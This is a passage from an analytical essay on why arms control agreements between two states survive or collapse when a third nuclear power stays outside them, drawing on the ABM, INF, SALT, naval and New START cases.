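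They could leave this open because the Soviet Union had other reasons to want the higher limit and the United States had other reasons to accept it. Semenov said the limits only partly made up for American advantages, and he particularly wanted the United States to close its submarine bases abroad. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared for the Moscow summit by the office of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, defended the higher Soviet limit without mentioning the allies. American submarines were quieter, spent more of their time within range of their targets and carried better missiles.

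### Why the superpowers could ignore smaller arsenals

In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, given in San Francisco in September 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. More than 2,200 weapons were on alert, and he said that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry.

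McNamara wanted a force that could retaliate against any single attacker or "combination of aggressors", even after a surprise attack. This was the more demanding version of the sizing rule, in which a state must be ready to face its rivals together. China had no missile that could reach the United States, but even if the United States had needed another 400 weapons for China, the total of 800 would have been little more than a third of those on alert. A surprise attack would have destroyed some of the rest, but the margin was still far larger than China could have used up in the following decade.

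The Interim Agreement also left the Soviet Union with more than 2,300 missile launchers, about 16 times as many as the British and French submarines carried. Because it limited launchers but not warheads, both superpowers could keep enlarging their arsenals by putting several warheads on each missile. Kissinger's office expected this to raise the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100 without new silos. Under such a loose limit, a third state could hardly make either superpower need more than the agreement allowed.

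Missile defence was different, because a defence too thin to stop a Soviet attack might still stop a few Chinese missiles. If the two superpowers banned defences, they would give up protection they might want mainly against third states.

### The American plan for a defence against China

The United States had planned a national defence against Chinese missiles. In 1965, a year after China's first nuclear test, a panel of scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson studied a proposal for one from the Army and Bell Laboratories, the main contractor. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000), a collection of declassified records, reports that the panel advised against it. The panel argued that China might get around the system with cruise missiles or missiles fired from submarines. The United States could also destroy China's long-range missiles before launch, since China was likely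 to have only a few. Above all, the system would work to some extent against Soviet missiles, so Moscow would build more of them.

McNamara accepted this argument. In a draft memorandum to Johnson, he warned that the Soviet Union would have to answer an American defence by enlarging its offensive force, which would leave the United States no safer. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff and influential members of Congress wanted a defence, and the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow.

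The administration's solution was to build a thin system and say it was for China. On 2 August 1967 Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow told him that McNamara was drafting a speech to announce a "Chinese-oriented thin ABM system". Rostow (1967) saw little danger from China, writing in his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant* that it had talked aggressively but behaved cautiously, and that American retaliatory power would deter it. The system would also give the Minuteman silos some protection against a Soviet attack.

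McNamara announced the decision in the San Francisco speech, most of which argued against missile defences. According to the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* (1967), he said a heavy system would give the Soviets a strong reason to build enough missiles to cancel it out. The thin system would cost $5 billion. A newspaper editorial in the CIA's files, *The Wrong Race* (1967), quoted his warning that "pressures will develop to expand it" into a system against the Soviet Union.

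The Pentagon later named the system Sentinel. An official announcement, which the LBJ Library (2025) has published, described it as a defence against the Chinese missile force of the mid-1970s, "assuming they go ahead to deploy such a force". China did not deploy a missile that could reach the continental United States until the early 1980s.

China's importance to the decision is doubtful. Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister, privately told McNamara that the Chinese rationale did not persuade him. Burr thinks the rationale let McNamara satisfy the Joint Chiefs, who hoped to expand the system later, without provoking Moscow. After taking office in 1969, Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and talked about China in his speeches, but his handwritten notes on a memo from Kissinger suggest that he cared more about the Soviet Union. Kissinger also doubted the Chinese rationale.

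Officials also disagreed about whether Safeguard could stop a Chinese attack. A review for the National Security Council in March 1970 recorded that some thought it could destroy 10 to 25 incoming warheads. Others thought China could use decoys to get a warhead past it and destroy one of the six largest American cities. Kissinger's aide Laurence Lynn also warned that "too much hammering on the Chinese threat" could harm the administration's attempts to talk to Beijing.

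### What the ABM Treaty banned

The ABM Treaty's first article barred each country from deploying a missile defence of its whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at either. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not combine into a regional defence. The treaty also banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. A 1974 protocol reduced the two sites to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept a site in North Dakota that Congress soon shut down.

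Article IX of the ABM Treaty forbade the parties to transfer strategic missile defences to other states or deploy them abroad. The United States therefore could not give its allies such a defence against Soviet or Chinese missiles, even if it went without one itself.

The terms were stricter than Kissinger had expected. In January 1970 he told Nixon that Moscow probably wanted a limited system to protect against attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on." That spring the United States proposed limiting defences to the two capitals. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) suggests that Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped the administration ask Congress for more sites. But the Soviets were interested, because they had decided that a race in defences would be worse for them than having no national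 defence against China.

Washington reached the same result for different reasons. Senators doubted that the Safeguard missile defence would work and feared it would speed up the arms race. In August 1969 they split evenly over the first two sites, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Kissinger's office wrote in 1972 that the full system could not have passed Congress "under any circumstances". The State Department's Ronald Spiers wanted a defence against China, but he conceded that the government would have to weigh it against the advantages of an agreement with Moscow. The United States gave up a defence that it probably could not have built, against missiles that China did not yet have. In return, the treaty kept the Soviet Union from building a national missile defence.

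The bargain slightly favoured the Soviet Union. Kissinger's office expected critics to complain that the Soviets would get some protection for Moscow against China, Britain and France, while the Americans had no comparable use for a site around Washington. Britain took the Moscow defence seriously enough to spend about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade that helped its missiles get through 100 interceptors.

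### The withdrawal clause

Both 1972 agreements allowed a party to withdraw after six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The party had to describe the events in its notice, but it did not need the other party to agree with its judgement.

In 1972 the Americans were mainly worried about Soviet missiles. On 9 May Smith told the Soviets that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could justify leaving the ABM Treaty. Kissinger's office assured critics in its briefing notes that the United States could leave if Soviet missiles threatened its retaliatory force. The treaty's withdrawal clause was broad enough to cover a third country's missiles too, although neither statement mentioned them.

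The START treaty of 1991, New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty contain similar clauses. Finke finds that only North Korea has used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause. It gave notice in 1993, then decided to stay, and left in 2003, citing American hostility. Many other parties do not recognise its departure, so states can dispute whether a party has left even when the clause leaves the decision to that party.

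Without such a clause, a country that wants to leave because of a third state has a much weaker legal case. Finke quotes Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a party leave over changed circumstances only if the original circumstances were essential to its consent, the parties did not foresee the change, and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. The United States would have struggled to meet this test in 2001. American officials had discussed defences against smaller nuclear powers for years before signing the ABM Treaty, so they could hardly have called the problem unforeseen.

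Unlike the naval escalator clauses, the withdrawal clause did not let a party exceed one limit and keep the rest. To build a larger missile defence against a third state, the United States had to either leave the ABM Treaty or persuade Moscow to amend it.

### From North Korea's missiles to the American withdrawal

In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket did not reach orbit, but the launch suggested that North Korea might eventually build a missile that could reach the United States. The following year Congress made it US policy to deploy a limited national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. The Senate passed its version by 97 votes to 3.

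In January 2000 President Bill Clinton's negotiators gave Russia a draft protocol to the ABM Treaty that would let each country defend its whole territory with 100 interceptors at one site. From March 2001, either could ask for new talks on larger defences. In an attached statement, the United States said it expected the missile threat from North Korea and Iran to grow and that it would then need more interceptors. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'* reproduces the text from a leaked Russian translation, whose authenticity Washington neither confirmed nor denied.

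Clinton offered deep cuts in offensive weapons in return, according to the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business*. The Americans also argued that Russia could easily overwhelm 100 interceptors, but Russia still refused to negotiate the change. It did not deny that such states might become a danger, the Acronym Institute noted at the time, and at a summit in June 2000 President Vladimir Putin offered a joint defence against them. Washington would accept this only as an addition to its own system (Boese 2000, *Little Progress on ABM, START at Moscow Summit*). Moscow mainly feared that the United States would start with a small system and then expand it, and the draft's provision for further talks probably added to that fear.

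*Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy* (Boese, 2000) reports that senior Republican senators also warned Clinton that the Senate would probably reject the kind of deal he had proposed. They wanted a larger defence than it allowed. Clinton told Putin that he expected George W. Bush to use missile defence in the election campaign to look tougher than the Democrats, according to a declassified record of their conversation published by the National Security Archive. In September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

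Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. The formal note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, said that several states were developing long-range missiles, and that states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction. It concluded that the United States had to develop and deploy defences for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies. In his remarks that day, Bush spoke of terrorists and "rogue states", and said the greatest threats to the United States and Russia no longer came from each other.

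Third states were therefore the official reason, and decent evidence suggests the concern was genuine. Clinton, who wanted to keep the treaty, had also sought permission for a defence against North Korea. By 2017, the system that Bush built had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack.

But many Republicans had wanted to escape the ABM Treaty's limits long before North Korea could be the reason. In the 1980s, as Burr recounts, the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the treaty to allow space-based defences against Soviet missiles. In 2001 neither North Korea nor Iran had a missile that could reach the continental United States, and North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017. The attacks of 11 September, though carried out with airliners rather than missiles, made it easier for Bush to win support for leaving the treaty.

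His strongest reply would have been that a defence takes years to develop and the treaty hindered testing. If the United States had waited for North Korea's first successful test, it might have had no defence for years afterwards. That is a good argument for changing the rules on testing and allowing a small system, but not for abandoning every limit, including those on the large defences that Moscow feared. Russia's refusal to amend the treaty explains some of the decision to abandon them all, and Republican opposition to the treaty itself explains much of the rest.

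Bush also thought the treaty had become less useful. The formal note said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. In 1972 the United States had given up a defence against China to stop the Soviet Union from building a national defence, but by 2001 Russia could not afford to build one. A fairly small threat from outside the treaty was therefore enough to outweigh its remaining benefit.

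The withdrawal did lead to the loss of another limit, START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. When Russia's parliament ratified START II in April 2000, it passed a law making American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a ground for leaving, as Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) shows. In June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II. The two countries still agreed that year to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, so they did not immediately return to an arms race.

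### How a defence against North Korea looked from Beijing

China never signed the ABM Treaty but benefited from it for thirty years, because the treaty barred the United States from building a nationwide missile defence. A small number of Chinese missiles was therefore enough to threaten American cities.

In 2000 China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, each with one warhead. Clinton's draft amendment to the ABM Treaty would have allowed 100 interceptors. If the United States had fired two at each incoming warhead, it could have engaged 50 warheads, more than twice as many as China could send. Russia had thousands of warheads, and the United States assured it that it could overwhelm the defence. This alarmed China, because the same reasoning implied that China could not.

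Interceptors often miss, and decoys can fool them, so the real system would have done much worse than this. But a cautious Chinese planner could not count on those failures. An American first strike might also destroy most of the 20 missiles before launch and leave the defence only a few to stop. Sha Zukang, China's top arms control official, warned in May 2000 that the American plan could force China to enlarge its nuclear force.

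Burr noted the same year that some critics suspected China's small force was the real target, though he did not say they were right. The State Department's James Kelly said in May 2001 that missile defence was no threat to China, according to a US government International Information Programs notice. Beijing had some reason to doubt this. In 1967 the United States had publicly justified a similar system as a defence against China while some of the system's supporters hoped to expand it against the Soviet Union, so a defence's stated target was a poor guide to its possible uses.

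China responded gradually, moving towards mobile missiles, missiles with several warheads and missile submarines, all of which make a force harder to destroy or intercept. Its warhead count grew slowly for most of the two decades after 2001 and began to rise rapidly only around 2020, which makes it hard to blame the expansion mainly on the end of the ABM Treaty. If China could deliver the 620 warheads it had by 2026, the 44 interceptors could have stopped only a small part of them.

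A larger defence would change that calculation. In January 2025 Trump ordered plans for one, later called Golden Dome, to protect the country against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The earlier system was officially meant to stop a few missiles from a weak state. The new order extended that purpose to stopping an attack by Russia or China, an expansion Moscow had feared in 2000. If the United States builds it, Beijing will have a stronger reason to keep adding warheads, and the strategic chain suggests that this would affect India and then Pakistan.

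### British and French missiles in the INF talks

The INF Treaty was a response to the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres that the Soviet Union started deploying in the late 1970s. The missile could hit all of Western Europe but not the continental United States, so the SALT limits did not cover it. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary.

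Talks on intermediate-range missiles opened in Geneva in November 1981. President Ronald Reagan proposed that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union have any. Moscow replied that it could not ignore the British and French missiles it also faced. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, if the United States deployed none.

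The Soviets counted 162 British and French missiles. France had 18 on land, and the other 144 were on the submarines Semenov had included in his total ten years earlier. Andropov's offer was less equal than it sounded, because 162 SS-20s would carry 486 warheads.

The United States refused to count British and French missiles. Britain and France were not at the talks, and both insisted that Washington could not bargain with their weapons. They kept these missiles to deter an attack on themselves and had not promised to use them for West Germany, the country most worried about the SS-20. American officials also objected in principle that if Moscow could match every other nuclear power combined, it would be stronger than each of them. In Europe, the Soviet Union would have 162 missiles while the United States had none.

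The Soviet complaint was reasonable too, since a British warhead would do the same damage to Moscow as an American one. Neither side gave way, and the Soviets walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the demand in stages after the United States and the Soviet Union resumed negotiations in 1985. In January 1986 he asked only that Britain and France not enlarge their forces. When he met Reagan at Reykjavik that October, he agreed to leave those forces out. Britain and France were then modernising their submarines with missiles that could attack more targets, so the threat Moscow had cited was growing when it dropped the demand.

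This suggests that British and French missiles had never made an agreement impossible. The Soviet Union did not need SS-20s to deter Britain and France, because it had thousands of longer-range warheads that could do so. Gorbachev also wanted to get rid of the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and a deal with Washington alone could achieve that.

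The treaty did need help from one ally. West Germany had 72 older Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union wanted them eliminated, but the United States said it could not negotiate about another country's missiles. In August 1987, Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to dismantle them once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. West Germany never became a party to the treaty, but its promise removed one of the last obstacles.

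### The SS-20s in Asia and the global ban

About a third of the SS-20s were in Soviet Asia, where they could reach China, Japan and American bases. At Reykjavik the two leaders provisionally agreed to remove all such missiles from Europe but let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Asia, enough to arm 33 SS-20s. The United States could keep 100 on its own territory.

China gave Moscow an obvious reason to want these missiles, because China had land-based missiles of similar range that could reach Soviet cities and the treaty would not bind it. On a simple application of the sizing rule, the Soviet Union should have refused a limit of zero.

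Yet in July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban. The treaty that he and Reagan signed in Washington on 8 December required both countries to eliminate all their land-based missiles in these ranges, wherever they were. Excerpts in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* (1987) describe a treaty on "their" missiles, meaning those of the two parties. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

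A complete ban was easier to check. If the Soviet Union had been allowed to keep 33 mobile missiles in Asia and a factory to maintain them, inspectors would have had to work out whether any missile they found was one of the 33. Under a ban, any missile would be a violation. Japan and China had also objected to a deal that left SS-20s in Asia, and Gorbachev was trying to improve relations with both.

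Moscow could accept a total ban on the missiles covered by the INF Treaty because it could still attack China with intercontinental missiles, submarines and bombers, which the treaty did not limit. Under the ban, both parties still had enough warheads against any third state. A total ban on one type of weapon can therefore leave a party with a comfortable margin if it has other weapons that serve the same purpose.

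### The attempt to bring in other countries

By the 2000s several countries near Russia, including China, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea, had missiles of the kind the INF treaty barred Russia from having. Putin complained about this in Munich in February 2007. The United States was less exposed because two oceans kept its mainland out of range of most such missiles, although its allies and bases in Asia were within range.

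In October 2007 the United States and Russia issued a joint statement at the United Nations calling on all countries to give up land-based missiles in the ranges covered by the INF Treaty. No other nuclear-armed state agreed. China, India and Pakistan relied on such missiles much more heavily than the two superpowers had, and a ban would have taken away most of their land-based missiles while leaving Russia and the United States with thousands of longer-range warheads.

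Russia could have left the treaty openly under the withdrawal clause, citing its neighbours' missiles. According to the United States, it instead began testing a banned land-based cruise missile, the 9M729, by 2008. Washington publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014 and later said that Russia had deployed the missile by 2017. Russia denied that the missile's range exceeded 500 kilometres. In December 2018 the NATO allies jointly declared Russia in violation, although the governments did not publish all of their evidence.

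Concern about China may have contributed to Russia's decision to violate the INF Treaty, but the evidence is weak. Russian officials had said for years that the treaty was unfair because it did not bind neighbours such as China. But press reports in 2019 placed most of the 9M729 units in European Russia, where they would be better placed to threaten NATO countries than China. The missiles are mobile, so their location is not conclusive. Russia could also have threatened Chinese targets with missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed.

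Russia accused the United States in turn, saying that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The United States had built the site to protect Europe from Iran. The Pentagon denied that the launchers could fire such missiles. But in August 2019, just after the treaty ended, it tested a land-based cruise missile from a launcher of the same family.

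### China and Russia in the withdrawal of 2019

Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He accused Russia of violating it and said the United States would develop the missiles it banned unless both Russia and China agreed not to. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the withdrawal took effect on 2 August. The notice cited Russia's violations as the "extraordinary events" that justified withdrawal.

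Many in Washington were at least as worried about China. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in April 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in China's Rocket Force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. Most of these missiles carried conventional warheads and could hit American bases, ships or allies in Asia in a war over Taiwan. China refused to join, arguing that its situation was different, and later made the same argument about the trilateral talks.

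The 95% figure shows how much China would have had to give up, but it is a poor measure of what the United States needed, because American ships, submarines and aircraft could carry missiles of the same range without breaking the treaty. Supporters of withdrawal replied that launchers on land were cheaper and harder to find than ships, and could fire from islands near China without tying up the navy. This advantage is real, but it depends on allies agreeing to accept the missiles. The defence secretary, Mark Esper, said the day after the treaty ended that he wanted to deploy land-based missiles in Asia fairly soon. The Army did not bring a suitable launcher to the Philippines until April 2024, when it sent one for an exercise and left it there afterwards.

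China had been building up its missiles since the 1990s, but neither the Bush nor the Obama administration responded by leaving the INF treaty. Obama stayed even after accusing Russia of cheating, partly because European allies wanted to keep the limit. If Russia had complied, Trump would have found it much harder to win NATO's support for leaving, and might not have tried. China's missiles probably mattered more in the decision not to repair the treaty. Russian compliance would have satisfied the Europeans, but the treaty would still have barred the United States from putting land-based missiles in Asia.

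After the withdrawal, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first. This promise meant little to governments that believed Russia had already deployed them. Russia dropped the promise in August 2025, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

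## When an outside state breaks a two-state limit and when it does not

The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years while several outside states had nuclear weapons, so the existence of a third state is not enough to end a limit. The table compares ten cases. Three of them, including one that India never accepted, had more than two parties. The last column gives the best explanation of each outcome that does not depend on the outside state.

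| Limit and parties | Outsider | Outsider's strength relative to the limit | Provision for outsiders | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval pact, 1902: Argentina, Chile | Brazil | Weak in 1902; by 1907 building ships stronger than any the pact left in service | None for a neighbour's build-up | Lapsed, and a new race followed | Lack of credit had stopped the earlier race, and credit returned |
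| Washington treaty, 1922: five naval powers | Germany, Soviet Union | Negligible | Right to ask for a conference | Japan gave notice in 1934 | Japan, a party, wanted equality |
| London treaty, 1930, Part III: United States, Britain, Japan | France, Italy | Too weak to threaten it | Escalator clause | Held until 1936 | France and Italy had little money and built against each other |
| Anglo-German agreement, 1935 | France, Soviet Union | Never pushed Germany up to its limit | Germany promised to ignore outsiders' building | Germany renounced it in 1939 | Hitler was preparing for war |
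| London treaty, 1936: United States, Britain, France | Japan | Battleships of over 60,000 tons, against a limit of 35,000 | Escalator clause | Limit rose to 45,000 tons | The parties wanted bigger ships themselves |
| Launcher freeze, 1972: United States, Soviet Union | Britain, France | 144 submarine launchers, against over 2,300 Soviet launchers | Withdrawal clause | Ran for its five years | It left warheads unlimited, so it cost little |
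| ABM Treaty, 1972: United States, Soviet Union | China, later North Korea | China had no missile that could reach the United States in 1972, nor North Korea in 2001 | Withdrawal clause | United States left in 2002 | Many Republicans opposed the treaty itself |
| INF Treaty, 1987: United States, Soviet Union | China, Britain, France | Any missile exceeded a limit of zero | Withdrawal clause | Ended in 2019 | Russia cheated |
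| Restraint regime, proposed 1998: India, Pakistan | China | Stronger than India, and beyond the missile range Pakistan had in mind | None | India refused | Kashmir, and India's lead in conventional forces |
| New START, 2010: United States, Russia | China | About 620 warheads in 2026, against 1,550 deployed | Withdrawal clause | Expired in 2026 | The war in Ukraine and the end of inspections |

Outside states had the clearest effect in two of these cases. Japan's shipbuilding led to a higher battleship limit, and China gave India a strong reason to refuse limits on missile range and submarines. Outside states partly explain what happened to the 1902 pact and the ABM Treaty, but their effect on the INF Treaty and New START is uncertain. The parties themselves ended the agreements of 1922 and 1935, and the other two limits survived.

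Ten cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that a limit can survive an outside state more easily when it leaves each party enough room to arm against that state, the parties have other ways to deal with it, they can adjust the limit, and they want the limit for reasons besides the number of weapons.

### How much room the limit leaves

The launcher freeze of 1972 best supports the first condition, because neither superpower needed anything like its full allowance against a third state. Pifer and Tyson (2016), in *Third-Country Nuclear Forces and Possible Measures for Multilateral Arms Control*, estimated that the American and Russian arsenals were still each about fifteen times larger than any other country's. India had no such surplus under Pakistan's terms.

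The INF Treaty lasted for three decades even though it allowed none of the missiles it covered. This is consistent with the argument above, because the Soviet Union had other weapons that could reach China, and those count towards its room to arm against China.

How quickly an outside state's buildup uses up the room under a limit also matters. Brazil went from a dreadnought design to construction in about three months, much less than the 18 months' notice Argentina owed Chile. China, by contrast, took about six years to double its arsenal, while New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. Argentina had to catch up with Brazil, and a generous limit in 1902 would not have prevented that.

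Governments also act on forecasts. The United States left the ABM Treaty before North Korea had a missile that could reach American territory, so a party that expects to lose its room may leave while it still has plenty.

### Other ways to deal with an outsider

A state can accept a limit that leaves it weaker than an outsider if an ally will make up the difference. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes how West Germany accepted the 1963 test ban treaty, which made it much harder for the country to develop a nuclear weapon, even though it faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. In return, the United States agreed to keep a large force there more or less permanently. Historians still dispute whether West Germany wanted a bomb, so it may not have given up much.

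India has had no such protector. Rajesh Rajagopalan, in his paper for Einhorn and Sidhu, describes India's partnerships with the United States, Japan and Australia as "soft-balancing", not military alliances. France was in a similar position in 1930, when it failed to get a British and American guarantee and stayed out of the cruiser limits.

A separate agreement with the outside state can also help. Britain signed one with Germany in 1935, and West Germany's promise to give up its Pershing missiles removed an obstacle to the INF Treaty.

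The American withdrawal from that treaty is the main evidence against this condition, because the United States left even though it could already threaten Chinese targets from ships and aircraft. A substitute therefore has to satisfy the government concerned, and a government that dislikes a treaty can always judge the substitutes inadequate.

### Whether the limit can adjust

The best support here comes from the 1936 naval treaty, whose parties raised one limit in response to Japan and kept the rest, including the limit on cruisers. The ABM Treaty's parties could amend it only if both agreed. Russia refused to amend it, and the United States withdrew. The naval treaty's clause for raising limits worked better because each party could use it on its own judgement.

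The evidence for adjustment is otherwise thin. The parties to the 1930 treaty hardly used their escalator clause, and the INF Treaty, which had no such clause, lasted much longer than either naval treaty. An escalator clause also doesn't help much against an outside state that builds faster or in secret, as Japan did with *Yamato*.

### Reasons besides numbers

Richard Nixon doubted the military merits of the 1972 agreements but signed them. According to Cameron, he wanted new weapons to bargain with, but the backlash against the Vietnam War had made Congress reluctant to pay for them. He also needed to show voters some progress towards peace. None of these reasons depended on what weapons China or France had.

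Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. He argues that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. A treaty whose supporters have different aims should be harder for an outside state to upset, since that state may give only some of them a reason to change their minds.

These other reasons can fade, however. Argentina and Chile badly needed to save money in 1902, but less so once they could borrow again. New START fits this condition less easily, because it expired even though American commanders valued its inspections. But those inspections had stopped in 2020, so the treaty was providing much less of what the commanders had valued.

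### Can two states gain while a third keeps arming?

Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, uses a simple game to show when restraint by two states is worthwhile even if a third does not join. Each of three equal states chooses whether to arm. A state that holds back loses 1 but creates a benefit of *r*, such as lower tension, which all three share equally. If two hold back, each of them receives 2*r*/3 − 1. When *r* is greater than 1.5, this is better than the zero that each state gets when all three arm.

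If *r* is 2, the two states that hold back get 1/3 each, and the third gets 4/3 without giving anything up. If all three hold back, each gets 1. The outsider therefore takes away most, but not all, of the gain from a two-state pact. The pact is still fragile, because either party could raise its own payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by arming.

The two might do better by offering the third a share of the gain to join. When all three hold back, the total gain rises from 2 to 3. If the third gets 5/3, each of the original two gets 2/3, double what they had before. Zagare compares this to the Washington conference, where the United States and Britain first agreed on a plan and then won Japan over with the promise about Pacific bases and by letting it keep its new battleship *Mutsu*. In 2020 the United States offered China nothing comparable.

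The game treats the three states as equals, but most of the outsiders in the table were weaker than the parties. It also assumes that the parties can pass benefits to one another, which is difficult when the benefit is safety. Zagare himself concludes that the conditions for ending a three-way race are restrictive.

Political scientist Samuel Huntington went further and argued that what looks like a race among three states is really several races between pairs. Zagare disagrees and cites the competition among Britain, the United States and Japan before 1922. But even if Huntington was right, India would have to use one arsenal in two separate races, and a limit agreed for one would still affect the other.

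An outside state can also lead two rivals to cooperate if both fear it. Cameron argues that worries about West Germany, China and other possible nuclear states helped to produce the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those treaties mainly restricted countries that did not yet have the bomb, so the superpowers gave up little they needed against each other. An outsider that threatens only or mainly one rival gives the other little reason to make concessions. Brazil threatened Argentina much more than it threatened Chile, and China threatens India but helps Pakistan.

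### Three-way ceilings and agreements without ceilings

Scholars disagree about whether adding the outside state to the agreement would solve the problem. IFSH (2020), a peace research institute in Hamburg, sees good reasons for talks among the United States, Russia and China, which could make crises less dangerous and give the three a place to discuss strategy. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* argues that equal ceilings would not be stable. Washington could not let Russia and China each match it, and they would not accept a combined total below that of the United States, Britain and France. If each of three states insisted on as many warheads as the other two combined, only zero would satisfy them all.

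Pifer and Tyson proposed an alternative to equal ceilings: the United States and Russia would make deeper cuts, and Britain, France and China would each promise not to increase their arsenals while those cuts continued. The promises would be political, so no state would have to sign a treaty that made it permanently inferior. The growth of China's arsenal since then has made such a promise more valuable to Washington and probably harder to get.

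Agreements that don't cap weapons avoid the sizing problem. A hotline or a notice of missile tests doesn't take away any weapon a party might need against an outside state, so India could accept such measures with Pakistan. The participants in Einhorn and Sidhu's project also recommended that India, Pakistan, China and the United States tell each other about nuclear accidents at sea and serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Brookings would go further and have the nuclear powers exchange data on their forces and plans instead of accepting binding caps. That may be hard because a state with a small arsenal may depend on secrecy to protect it.

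### Inspection as the main obstacle

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict between openness and safety is the main reason states seldom limit their arms. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but monitoring can reveal where a state's weapons are or how weak its defences have become. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than a state can safely allow. In their model, without this conflict there would always be an agreement that both sides preferred to arming, however tempting it was to cheat.

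The theory also predicts that states can agree to limit weapons that each can watch from outside, but can limit others only if inspections reveal few secrets. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the wars but not armies or aircraft. Spies could see a battleship under construction, while civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military production. Checking those would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have shown how few war supplies it had.

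Their explanation fits several cases better than one based on outside states. Satellites made the 1972 launcher freeze possible by letting each side count the other's silos, and the influence of a third state doesn't explain why a similar proposal had failed in 1964. Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 also fits, since Putin objected to American inspections. China's refusal to join the talks fits both explanations, because China had fewer weapons and relied more on hiding them.

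The INF talks alone cannot show whether narrower inspections, the exclusion of British and French missiles, or better superpower relations mattered most to the agreement. In the first round, Washington proposed inspections almost anywhere at any time, then decided that these would expose too many of its own secrets. In the second, the two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor to check missiles leaving a factory without revealing the designs of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman think this change was critical, but Gorbachev also dropped the demand to count British and French missiles in that round. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* adds that the treaty both reflected and encouraged better relations between the superpowers.

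Inspection does less to explain India's refusal. Other countries can track a long-range missile test, and India rejected the restraint regime before anyone had worked out how to check it. Inspection also does not explain why the ABM Treaty ended, since an inability to monitor Russia was not Washington's reason for leaving. The theory better explains why states never reach an agreement, or limit only certain weapons, than why they abandon an agreement they can check.

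Coe and Vaynman's model has only two states, but an outsider could make inspections more dangerous. Britain feared that France would stop trusting its promise of help against Germany if France learned how weak Britain was. India might similarly worry that anything it showed Pakistani inspectors would reach China.

### Pretexts and the choice of cases

Governments have reason to exaggerate a third state's importance, since blaming it is less awkward than admitting that they distrust the other party or do not want a limit at all. How a government acts when it wants an agreement is better evidence of how much that state matters. Moscow stopped insisting on including British and French missiles in 1986, and Washington stopped insisting on China's immediate participation in July 2020. None of these outside states had become weaker, so both demands were at least partly negotiable.

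It also looks doubtful that Russia was sincere in 2013 when it demanded that other nuclear states join the next round of cuts. Pifer and Tyson note that Moscow had earlier sought concessions to make up for British and French forces, and that after 2010 it was more interested in discussing missile defence and conventional weapons than further cuts. Still, deeper cuts would have narrowed Russia's lead over Britain and France, so the concern may have been partly real.

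A government can also hide an outside state's importance. Zagare believes that China was the real target when the United States left the INF Treaty, although American officials blamed Russian cheating. His main evidence is the American push for three-way talks in 2019. This is suggestive, but the push could also have been an attempt to avoid extending New START.

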